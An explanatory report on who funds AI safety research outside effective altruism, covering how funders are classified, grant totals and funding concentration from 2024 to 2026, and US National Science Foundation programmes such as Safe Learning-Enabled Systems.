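# Who funds AI safety research outside effective altruism, and how funding shapes the research

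## What counts as AI safety research and as a funder outside effective altruism

AI safety research is work on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially highly capable ones, from causing serious harm. Researchers study how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), test them for dangerous abilities, explain what happens inside them (interpretability), and keep them reliable when conditions change or someone tries to trick them (robustness). Governments, universities, companies and private foundations fund this work. Most of the philanthropic money comes from donors aligned with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, based on explicit comparisons. Any estimate of what everyone else contributes depends on what counts as safety research and which funders count as part of the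 movement.

### Narrow and broad definitions

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe two conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, AI safety consists of all projects that aim to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, including research on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field concerns only or mainly catastrophic harms from future systems, such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad conception, and say that researchers and organisations often profess it but work with the narrow one. They argue, as part of their case, that a boundary between fields has more effect on whose research counts and which experts policymakers hear when funding bodies build it into their programmes.

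Published work gives the broad view some support. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) screened 2,783 papers and kept 383 that dealt with making AI safe in general. The largest group concerned noise and outliers in data, and attacks on models formed a separate cluster. The search terms guaranteed part of this result because they included every word beginning with "robust". The review also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. It is good evidence that a large body of safety research is not framed around catastrophic risk, but it does not reliably show what share of the field that research makes up.

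A middle course is more practical for counting money than either conception. The narrow count includes only research on catastrophic risk. The broad count adds robustness, interpretability and reliability, but excludes most work on bias and privacy, which falls under the neighbouring field of AI ethics.

Adversarial robustness shows how much the choice of definition matters. A model is adversarially robust if it resists inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors, such as a small sticker on a stop sign that can make a self-driving car's software read it as a speed limit. Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned foundation, recommended $1.43 million over three years to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for Aleksander Mądry's research on the topic "as a means to improve AI safety". MIT also held an award for adversarial robustness from the National Science Foundation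 (NSF), the United States agency for basic research, between August 2018 and July 2021. That award came from a cybersecurity programme, and the project summary, CPS-VO's *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, describes the work in terms of security and reliability in areas such as health care and finance. A broad count of AI safety funding would include both grants. A count limited to grants with a stated aim of reducing catastrophic risk would include only Open Philanthropy's, which it gave under the heading of risks from advanced AI.

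A focus on existential risk doesn't settle the matter either. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) is about existential risk, yet it lists robustness as one of four areas of safety research, along with monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". An estimator who sorts grants by topic could therefore include the NSF award even in a narrow count, although the grant's stated purpose excludes it.

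Searching for the word "safety" also misses relevant research, because funders may classify it as security. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Science Foundation (NSF) call for proposals on guaranteeing the safety of machine learning, excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. The NSF funds that research under security instead, for example through *Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World*, a $599,991 award and the source of the stop-sign example. The security label now also covers topics closer to the centre of the narrow field. Griffin (2026) reports in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, a post on a vendor's blog, that the NSF and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA have started a university forum on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness for national security.

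Researchers often combine these sources in a single project. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges support from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the NSF, the German research ministry, DARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, Google and Open Philanthropy. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on defending language models against instructions that attackers hide in the text the models read, lists gifts from the Noyce Foundation, Google, NVIDIA, Tinker and Open Philanthropy. Neither paper gives amounts, so these lists are evidence that the funders overlap but not of who paid most.

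### How effective altruism came to dominate the philanthropy

EA-aligned donors began funding AI safety when few others were interested, partly because of how they choose causes. Cari Tuna runs the philanthropy that she and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, finance. She told Forbes India that they weigh a cause's importance, its tractability and its neglectedness, meaning how few other people work on it. A small field concerned with a possible catastrophe meets the neglectedness criterion almost by definition.

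The couple set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Its partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which became a separate organisation in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* dates the organisation's first support for AI safety to 2015 and describes an early focus on building institutions and training people. The organisation has since paid for scholarships, courses and mentoring programmes, so it influences the field through people's careers as well as through projects.

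Two other funds supplemented it. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes small grants, mostly between $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals and new projects. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019, and most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI. These sources were never fully separate. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has also given to that fund. A fourth large source, the FTX Future Fund, opened and collapsed in 2022.

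By October 2025 the leading funder, Coefficient Giving, was itself uneasy about the concentration of funding. Its article *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asks other donors to correct the two funders' blind spots. The article also invites donors to seek Coefficient Giving's advice, which more than 20 individuals giving to AI safety already take. New donors who take this advice increase the supply of money more than they increase the number of people who choose the grants.

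### Three tests for an EA-aligned funder

Because the people who pay for grants may not be the ones who choose them, this report tests money and choice separately. The *money test* is whether most of a funder's budget comes from donors who give on effective altruist grounds. The *choice test* is whether people from the movement, or its method of comparing causes, determine who gets grants. The *aims test* is whether the funder's stated purpose is to do the most good across causes, or to prioritize reducing existential risk above other goals.

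Coefficient Giving meets all three criteria. When a funder meets only some of them, money and choice should count for more than aims, because a defence ministry or a computer scientist can worry about catastrophic AI without being influenced by effective altruism. Five cases show how this rule applies.

Schmidt Sciences is the easiest funder to classify. It is financed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. It supports academic research across several sciences, and its AI programme includes work to speed up AI capabilities as well as work on safety. It is outside effective altruism both in where its money comes from and in how it chooses what to fund. Its aims overlap with those of EA-aligned funders only in its work on safety.

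The OpenAI Foundation also counts as a funder outside effective altruism, despite its early ties to the movement. Good Ventures put $30 million into OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Forbes India describes OpenAI as founded in part on effective altruist principles. Today the foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its work on "AI resilience", and its other causes include life sciences and support for communities. The foundation is not fully independent, though, because its assets rise and fall with a company whose models safety researchers study.

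The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants, is harder to classify. Tuna and Moskovitz gave it $1 million about a decade ago, but it later received a far larger cryptocurrency donation, worth roughly $600 million. It runs its own programmes and has also put money into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. Its aims look EA-aligned, since it offers fellowships specifically for existential safety. Its funding does not, and whether its choice of grants does depends on the programme. "Non-EA, with close ties" seems the fairest description, and a tally that uses it should report totals with and without the institute.

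Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that started in 2019, is by contrast EA-aligned in its aims and choice of causes. It funds work on AI misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, the welfare of AI systems and animal welfare, a combination that is hard to explain except by effective altruism's way of choosing causes. The source of its money is harder to classify, because it also invests for profit in the fields it cares about, and returns on an AI company are different from a donation by an effective altruist.

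The tests give the most different results for government funds with EA-aligned partners. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had a planned budget of $20 million, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the peer review and made the awards, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read unattributed reviews. The fund is therefore non-EA by who chose the grants, and three-quarters non-EA by where the money came from. The partners may have had more say earlier, since the call describes the programme as building on the joint goals of all three organisations. Open Philanthropy describes its contribution as money that the NSF "will regrant", so adding Open Philanthropy's grants and the NSF's programme budget together counts the $5 million twice.

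The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million led by the British government's AI Security Institute, is harder to classify. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund to which Coefficient Giving refers donors. The institute lists the backers without amounts, so the money test is inconclusive. Its expert advisers, who guide the research focus, include the chief executive of Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, and academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. It counts as a non-EA fund because a government leads it, but the ideas behind its choices are clearly shared with effective altruism.

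Some funders decline the effective altruist label. Tuna, whose giving defines the EA-aligned side of the field, prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". The label became a liability after the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was convicted of fraud. Self-description is therefore weak evidence, and none of the three tests relies on it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that many people who work on safe AI do not share the movement's moral theories, and an acknowledgement to Open Philanthropy does not show that a researcher holds them.

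### The forms that money takes

A funder's influence also depends on the form of its support. Practice varies between institutions, but the usual division of control is as follows.

| Form | What the recipient gets | What the funder controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money for a proposed project | Which project to support, its budget and its reporting duties |
| Contract | Payment for specified work | The task, the deadline and often the use of the results |
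| Studentship | A doctoral place with fees and living costs | The number of places, the host and the broad subject |
| Fellowship | Support for a named person | Who receives it, and sometimes the field |
| Gift | Money with few binding conditions | Who receives it, and whether to give again |
| Compute credits | Time on a provider's computers | What the support can buy, and from whom |

Funders can be selective even when they give money as a gift. When Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 to Stanford University for research on machine learning security, one of its main reasons was its high opinion of one PhD student, Florian Tramèr. Contracts can be very small, such as the one Open Philanthropy used to reimburse four researchers for $2,351 of technology costs in a robustness study. It does not usually publish its contractor agreements, so public lists of its grants omit some of its spending.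 Compute credits matter most to academics who cannot afford large experiments. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, Amazon has offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in credits, which can cover experiments but not students' living costs.

University grants normally go to the institution, but one researcher is responsible for the work. This *principal investigator*, usually a professor, writes the proposal, hires the staff and reports to the funder. If the investigator changes universities, the grant tends to move too. Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* records a $200,000 grant for work under Professor Chaowei Xiao. When he moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the remaining $180,707 went there too. Students also depend on these grants. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research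 (2023)* describes $114,000 for salaries and other costs of two graduate students in one professor's laboratory. A doctoral student funded this way has a *research assistantship* and works on the project for which the professor won the money.

The host institution also takes a share of many grants for buildings and administration. These *indirect costs* are usually charged as a percentage of the research's direct costs. At a rate of 50%, for example, a project with $200,000 of salaries, equipment and travel costs the funder $300,000. A funder that caps the rate at 10% pays $220,000 for the same research, and the university has to cover the other $80,000 of overhead from other sources or go without. Two grants of equal size can therefore fund quite different amounts of research.

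## What the grant totals show about size and concentration

Estimates of total AI safety funding are mostly sums of publicly recorded grants. Whoever compiles an estimate picks the funders, downloads each one's list of grants, decides which grants concern AI safety, and assigns each to a year. If a funder publishes nothing, the compiler guesses the amount. The totals are good enough for rough comparisons, but each of these choices can change them by millions of dollars.

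Manifund, a platform on which donors fund projects in public, runs a database called Trace that merges more than 20 sources, including tax filings. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from over 700 funders when it launched in August 2026. By November the total was $3.5 billion, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Manifund's regularly updated digest of funders. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, so some may be wrong, and that the figures for funders who don't report are best guesses. Itemised grants account for only 9% of the $47 million that Trace attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

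Award dates can also distort yearly totals. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records a two-year grant of $1.8 million with a single award date, April 2024. Counting grants by award date puts all of it in 2024, although the recipient, a nonprofit research organisation, had two years to spend it. When multi-year grants are growing, this method overstates how much money researchers have in the latest year.

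Funders also add and re-date grants long after a year ends. Manifund saw the 2025 total of one Coefficient Giving fund fall from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks. Commenters on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) similarly complained that figures for a recent year depend heavily on when funders publish. One added that being "an EA funder" is not a yes-or-no matter, and that grantmakers missing from the data may supply most of the money usually called EA funding.

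### Two counts with different boundaries

Grants in 2024 totalled $111.2 million, according to a count finished in January 2025. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million and the NSF $10 million. Superalignment Fast Grants, OpenAI's programme for outside researchers, gave $9.9 million. The rest was $5 million from the Future of Life Institute, $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, $3 million from the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies), $1.5 million from Manifund and $1 million from others.

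The rows of Manifund's bulletin add up to about $566 million for 2025, roughly five times the 2024 count, and $1.85 billion for 2026, roughly three times the 2025 total. Funding did grow very fast, but a good part of the first increase comes from differences in how the two compilers counted.

The 2024 count covered research on risks from advanced AI, and its compiler tried to isolate the AI share of each fund. Manifund also counts policy work, training and events, and sometimes includes a funder's whole budget. Its 2025 figure of $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund covers all causes; a separate breakdown of that year's recommendations put the AI portion at about $29 million. The two lists also include different funders. The 2024 count leaves out Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Manifund leaves out all governments and most company programmes,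 though it lists several of them as omissions.

The largest discrepancy concerns Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million, more than two and a half times the $63.6 million in the 2024 count. Grants published late probably explain some of the gap, and the wider scope of the organisation's figure explains some more. For 2025, the organisation's own figure is the lower one. It reports $351 million, while Manifund gets $409 million by adding two of Coefficient Giving's public funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

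Manifund's figure of $1 billion for Coefficient Giving in 2026 is better supported than most figures in that column. It started as an allocation to catastrophic risks as a whole, but in September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI work alone, not counting biosecurity, and that it had committed $352 million in August. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also gives a figure of over $1 billion, but that one covers all causes in 2025. Both figures are commitments, and recipients will spend some of the money over several years. The 2026 total includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and that year's awards include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

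The other large entries for 2026 are less certain. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising over $130 million of grants for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that the organisation has since removed. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from donors in several countries, aimed for about $100 million by the end of the year and had mobilised over $60 million by August.

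### Calculating the concentration

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. Squaring gives large funders more weight than small ones. The index is 1 for a single funder and 0.1 for ten equal funders. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

Manifund's figures for 2025 work out as follows.

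| Funder | 2025 giving | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72.2% | 0.522 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 10.6% | 0.011 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6.2% | 0.004 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | 5.3% | 0.003 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | 2.6% | 0.001 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 1.8% | under 0.001 |
| Manifund | $6M | 1.1% | under 0.001 |
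| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 0.2% | under 0.001 |
| Total | $566M | 100% | 0.541 |

The effective number of funders is one divided by 0.541, or about 1.8. Eight organisations gave money, but funding was more concentrated than if two funders had given equal amounts. Some figures lower in the table are uncertain. The Tactical Opportunities Fund's $15 million is an estimate, and the Long-Term Future Fund's $1.2 million is far below the $5–6 million a year it gave until 2024. Doubling or halving either figure would barely change the index, because Coefficient Giving's term makes up nearly all of it. Even if the other 28% were split among a hundred small donors, Coefficient Giving's 72% share would keep the effective number below two.

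The same arithmetic applied to the other years, and to some corrected versions of them, gives these results.

| Figures used | Top share | Index | Effective funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 count, unchanged | 57% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 2024, with Coefficient Giving at its own $168M | 78% | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 2024, the same plus $30M for Longview | 68% | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
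| 2025, with Coefficient Giving at its own $351M | 69% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2026, Manifund's expectations | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2026, lower figures for four other funders | 67% | 0.47 | 2.1 |

In the corrected rows, the concentration index is about 0.5 in both 2024 and 2025. These rows use Coefficient Giving's own totals for both years and include $30 million for Longview in 2024. That estimate is reasonable because Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure. Without these corrections, the first and fourth rows show a large increase in concentration.

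Whether concentration fell in 2026 depends on money that other funders had promised or planned. The last row of the table keeps Coefficient Giving at $1 billion but includes only $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation and $60 million for Astralis, and it holds Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels. With these figures, concentration barely falls. The figures are deliberately pessimistic, since both Longview and Macroscopic expected to give more than in 2025. The field probably had about two effective funders in 2024 and 2025, and between two and three in 2026.

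### The share from outside effective altruism

The concentration index doesn't account for the type of funder. A field could have many funders who all come from one movement, or one dominant funder with no connection to that movement. Calculating the non-EA share requires applying the tests of who supplies the money and who chooses the grants.

In the 2024 count, people outside effective altruism allocated $22.9 million from the NSF, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum's fund. That is 21% of the total, or 25% with the Future of Life Institute included. Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the NSF programme's budget, so counting by source of money lowers the share to 18%, or 23% with the institute. If Open Philanthropy actually gave $168 million, all of these percentages shrink, and the 21% becomes 11%.

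Schmidt Sciences is the only clearly non-EA funder in Manifund's 2025 table, and its $10 million is 1.8% of the total. Adding the $7.1 million that the Future of Life Institute gave that year raises the non-EA share to 3%. The share was 21% in 2024, but the three funders behind that figure are missing from the 2025 table, so the drop doesn't show that non-EA funders left the field. Even so, the growth in private philanthropy during 2025 came overwhelmingly from EA-aligned funders.

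The money test gives a less certain result. Under a generous reading, money from Longview's clients, the Tactical Opportunities Fund's donors and Macroscopic's investment returns might count as non-EA, which would bring the 2025 share to 20%. The share is at most that high, since some of those donors surely give for effective altruist reasons. It is also a poor guide to which research gets chosen, because EA-aligned staff advise on or select many of the grants.

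The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences would together supply 15% of the total expected for 2026, or 9% if the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million. Counting the donors behind Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and a new fund set up by the German investor Jan Beckers as non-EA raises the 15% to 39%. Effective altruism's share of funding decisions is therefore probably falling, but most of the change comes from one donor, the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in an AI company.

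### Double counting and missing governments

The same money can also be counted twice outside the NSF programme. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* reproduces the record of a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant from June 2024, which FAR.AI was to use to make its own grants for technical safety research. Adding FAR.AI's grants to Open Philanthropy's would count the $12 million twice, and sorting the money by recipient would credit FAR.AI with a research budget that it passed to others.

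In two known cases, the 2024 total counts Open Philanthropy's money twice. Open Philanthropy gave about $2.5 million a year to the NSF programme, and it also supported the Long-Term Future Fund. If it still supplied about 40% of that fund's money, as it did in 2022, removing the double counting lowers the total by about $4 million and raises the index from 0.36 to 0.39.

Dustin Moskovitz now gives money through several channels. He put $29.0 million into the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, compared with Jaan Tallinn's $34.1 million. He also offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where part-time evaluators advise several donors at once. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, received $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient Giving. BlueDot had given about $9 million in small grants in 2026 by November, from which Manifund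 extrapolates $11 million for the full year. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund.

Removing these overlaps from the 2026 table raises the largest funder's share from 54% to 56% and the index from 0.33 to 0.35. The correction groups Moskovitz's contributions with Coefficient Giving's, drops BlueDot's grants and subtracts what the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund. It assumes that Moskovitz's gifts come on top of Coefficient Giving's billion, and it attributes that whole billion to him, though the organisation also directs other donors' money. Even so, the small changes support Manifund's view that repeated entries don't substantially change the big picture.

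Leaving out governments has a bigger effect. Counting all of Britain's £27 million Alignment Project (about $35 million) as one government's spending in 2025 would lower Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 68% and raise the effective number of funders from 1.8 to 2.1. That overstates government funding, since several companies and foundations share the project's cost. Governments and other missing funders would have needed to supply about $252 million in 2025 to bring Coefficient Giving below half of that year's total.

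An early forecast for 2024 shows how much counting more kinds of funding can change the result. Its $189 million total included $20 million for the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute and $30 million for research inside AI companies. Those figures give an index of 0.25, equivalent to four equal funders. The forecast also included $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, but the amount in the later count was only about $5 million. Correcting this raises the index to 0.30, equivalent to 3.3 equal funders.

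Funding for university research is even harder to estimate. One estimate for 2023 put academia's contribution between $220,000 and $64 million, with $1 million as a cautious best guess. The low figure covers only academics linked to effective altruism, while the high one includes work by others. If $64 million were right for 2024 and none of it overlapped with the rest, half of that year's $175 million would have come from outside the movement. Using Open Philanthropy's $168 million instead reduces this share to 31%. There is therefore good evidence that EA-aligned money dominates philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risk, but it is much less certain that it dominates AI safety research, broadly defined.

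### What a "multi-funder" package can contain

Field-wide totals and lists of supporters may both hide how much an organisation depends on its largest funder. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced over $30 million of new commitments. It named five principal supporters but gave no amount for any of them: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a policy research centre) and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI presented this "diverse funding base" as a source of independence and as protection against changes in the funding environment.

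Coefficient Giving's share was very large. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the September 2025 grant record, which shows $28,675,000 over three years for a larger technical team, fellowships and internships, and a governance team. If the package came to exactly $30 million and included this whole grant, Coefficient Giving supplied 96% of it, and the other four funders shared about $1.3 million. Because the total was given only as "over $30 million", Coefficient Giving's share could be lower. At $33 million it would be 87%, which still gives at most 1.3 effective funders. The record also lists an earlier award in April 2025, so the share may instead be higher.

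Small funders can still matter to an organisation like FAR.AI, because a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a project that the main funder would not have chosen, or keep staff employed while a larger application is pending. But the other four funders could hardly have paid for the planned growth from 15 researchers to more than 30. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, FAR.AI would be left with funders who provide very little of its money.

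### How the money compares with people and company budgets

By one estimate, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Dividing Manifund's 2025 total by 1,100 gives roughly $515,000 per person, but this can't be used to estimate what a researcher costs, because philanthropy did not pay the roughly 90 technical staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta or the 50 at the British institute. The estimate also leaves out many academics who do safety research at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety.

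The number of technical staff has risen by about 21% a year, while Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and were on course to nearly triple in 2026. Unless hiring speeds up sharply, much of the extra money will have to go to something other than additional researchers. Coefficient Giving says it encourages grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent. It also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact.

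Very few people decide where this money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, predicts that a new AI grantmaker will move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Schmidt Sciences gave a third of that $30 million to AI safety in all of 2025. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The concentration index treats the organisation as a single chooser, which may overstate concentration, because the 43 staff on its AI teams may disagree about what is worth funding and delegation lets more of them act on their own view. But they share a strategy and an employer, and an applicant whom one of them has turned down may find no other funder of similar size.

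The field looks smaller when measured by recipients' budgets than by grant totals. In its summary of the *State of AI Report 2025*, Air Street Press (2025) put the combined 2025 spending of 11 major American safety organisations at $133 million, less than a quarter of Manifund's total for that year. The figures are compatible because Manifund's total includes multi-year awards to hundreds of recipients, many of them working on policy or training.

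Air Street Press added that frontier AI companies spend more than $133 million in a day. It did not specify which companies or costs it meant, and the claim holds only if they together spend over $48 billion a year. Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, puts the planned capital spending of four large American cloud companies at roughly $733 billion for 2026. That is about $2 billion a day, slightly more than Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in the whole year. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, discusses giving from new AI fortunes, which could narrow the gap.

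The largest unknown is how much AI companies spend on safety research by their own staff. One estimate for 2023 was $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture combined, with a range of $19–54 million. The estimate multiplies the size of each safety team by an average salary, then doubles the result to cover other costs. The doubling is based on two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. Companies probably use far more computing power per researcher than either nonprofit, so the estimate was likely too low even for 2023.

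That estimate is a poor guide to the present. At an assumed average salary of $500,000, the same method gives $90 million for the roughly 90 technical safety staff counted at the four large companies in 2025, without allowing for heavier computing. Benaich reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $105 billion by late summer 2026. If the two companies spent 1% of that on safety research, on topics chosen by their own managers, they would match everything Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year.

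## United States government programmes and their rules

The United States government pays for AI safety research through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which gives grants for basic research, and through defence and intelligence agencies, which more often buy research under contract. Two programmes have been explicitly about safety or something close to it. The NSF ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 and 2024, and in June 2026 it announced AI Forge with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The NSF also funds safety research through grants with other labels.

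| Programme | Amount | Who may apply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, smaller awards | Up to $800,000 over three years | US colleges, universities and research nonprofits | Closed since January 2024 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, larger awards | $800,001 to $1.5 million over up to four years | The same | Closed since January 2024; some awards may run until 2028 |
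| Ordinary NSF research grants | For example, $599,991 for one robustness project | Mostly US universities; each call sets its own rules | Continuing |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million over 12 months in the first cycle | US universities and military academies, one proposal each | Selecting its first projects; none active in late August |

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The National Science Foundation published its call in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. It planned to spend $10 million on each round, including Open Philanthropy's contribution, and expected to make about nine awards a round. Up to five would be "Foundation Projects" of at most $800,000 each and up to four would be "Synergy Projects" of at most $1.5 million each, so nine awards at the maximum sizes would use the full $10 million.

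Accredited American colleges and universities could apply, as could American nonprofits with a direct role in research or education, such as independent laboratories. A nonprofit safety lab might therefore have qualified, but a company or a foreign university could not have led a project. A university could submit any number of proposals, although each researcher could join only one per deadline. The eligibility rules did not mention citizenship, but they barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The NSF set no special limit on indirect costs. It forbade applicants to offer their own money, so a rich university couldn't improve its chances by paying part of a project's costs.

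Applicants had to explain in plain English what "safe" meant for the whole system, then define it precisely enough to prove or measure. They also had to list the conditions under which the guarantee would hold and describe how they would check it. A team working on self-driving cars would have to specify the weather and traffic it assumed. Synergy Projects had to include experiments on a real system, or the NSF would return the proposal without review. The NSF also ruled out projects that would make a system safer only as a by-product of making it more accurate, which stopped researchers from presenting ordinary performance work as safety research.

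The NSF described some concerns close to those of people who work on catastrophic risk. Its examples of unsafe behaviour included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". It also invited work on "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting" the internal logic of models, to find behaviour that testing them from the outside would miss.

Most awards in the first round went to other problems. The NSF (2023) announced the round's 11 awards, worth $10.9 million, on 31 October. Nine of the listed projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems, or general methods for systems that learn by trial and error or encounter unfamiliar data. In one, researchers at the University of Virginia use rare but realistic traffic scenarios to find failures in autonomous vehicle software. Another, a Foundation Project by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, studies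 how much risk a system should accept to learn about an unknown environment. It is one of the university's two awards (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*).

Only two projects are about generative AI. A Harvard team is seeking mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended, and researchers in Los Angeles and Illinois are developing ways to verify and enforce limits on what such systems generate. None of the 11 summaries mentions interpretability.

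The form of the call probably contributed to this result. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the programme's grantees came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (software-operated machines) or formal methods (proving that a system meets a specification). These fields already had ways of stating safety precisely. One safety condition for a quadrotor, for example, is that it never hits the ceiling. The workshop's participants found safety for chatbot users much less well defined. The timing may also have contributed, since the first deadline came six months after the release of ChatGPT. The NSF does not publish rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers turned down work on language models or whether few people proposed it.

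Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, organised the workshop in February 2025 partly to widen this group. He and his colleagues invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing, and one of the four working groups discussed attacks on language models and defences against them. The NSF had excluded security against adversaries from the programme, but participants treated it as one of three kinds of safety. The other two were keeping a system within safe states and protecting the people who interact with it. The guests included Chaowei Xiao, whose robustness research Good Ventures had funded separately, so the government programme and EA-aligned funders drew on some of the same people.

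The participants also argued for more public money. They said companies give safety less priority because it is hard to sell, which makes it a particularly good subject for academics with government grants. Most of the participants were academics who stood to gain from such grants. Companies do have commercial reasons to prevent some failures, such as a chatbot insulting customers, so the argument is stronger for research whose benefits no single company can capture, such as methods for certifying other people's systems.

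The programme has not continued under its own name. A report by the Potomac Officers Club, a trade group for government contractors, gives January 2024 as the final deadline, and the National Science Foundation now lists the programme as archived. Researchers are still spending the money. According to a copy of one award on GrantEngine, a commercial grant directory, the grant provides up to $400,000 for work that includes tests on small autonomous cars. The copy gives a date of 31 July 2027, which is probably when the grant ends. A four-year award from the second round could last into 2028. Unless the NSF opens another call of this kind before then, the award's holders will have gone four years without one.

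### Safety research under other labels

Researchers don't need a dedicated programme to get NSF money for safety research. The agency judges every proposal by its intellectual merit (what the work would add to knowledge) and its broader impacts (how it would benefit society). A project on adversarial robustness can meet both criteria as computer security research. The MIT award and the $599,991 robustness project described earlier both did, and neither needed a case about catastrophic risk.

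A programme can also sound more focused on safety than it is. Michael Littman, an NSF official who discussed Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the press, also mentioned Robust Intelligence. According to the Potomac Officers Club, that programme explores the power and limits of the core algorithms behind AI, a much wider subject than robustness. Counting its whole budget as safety spending would greatly overstate the total.

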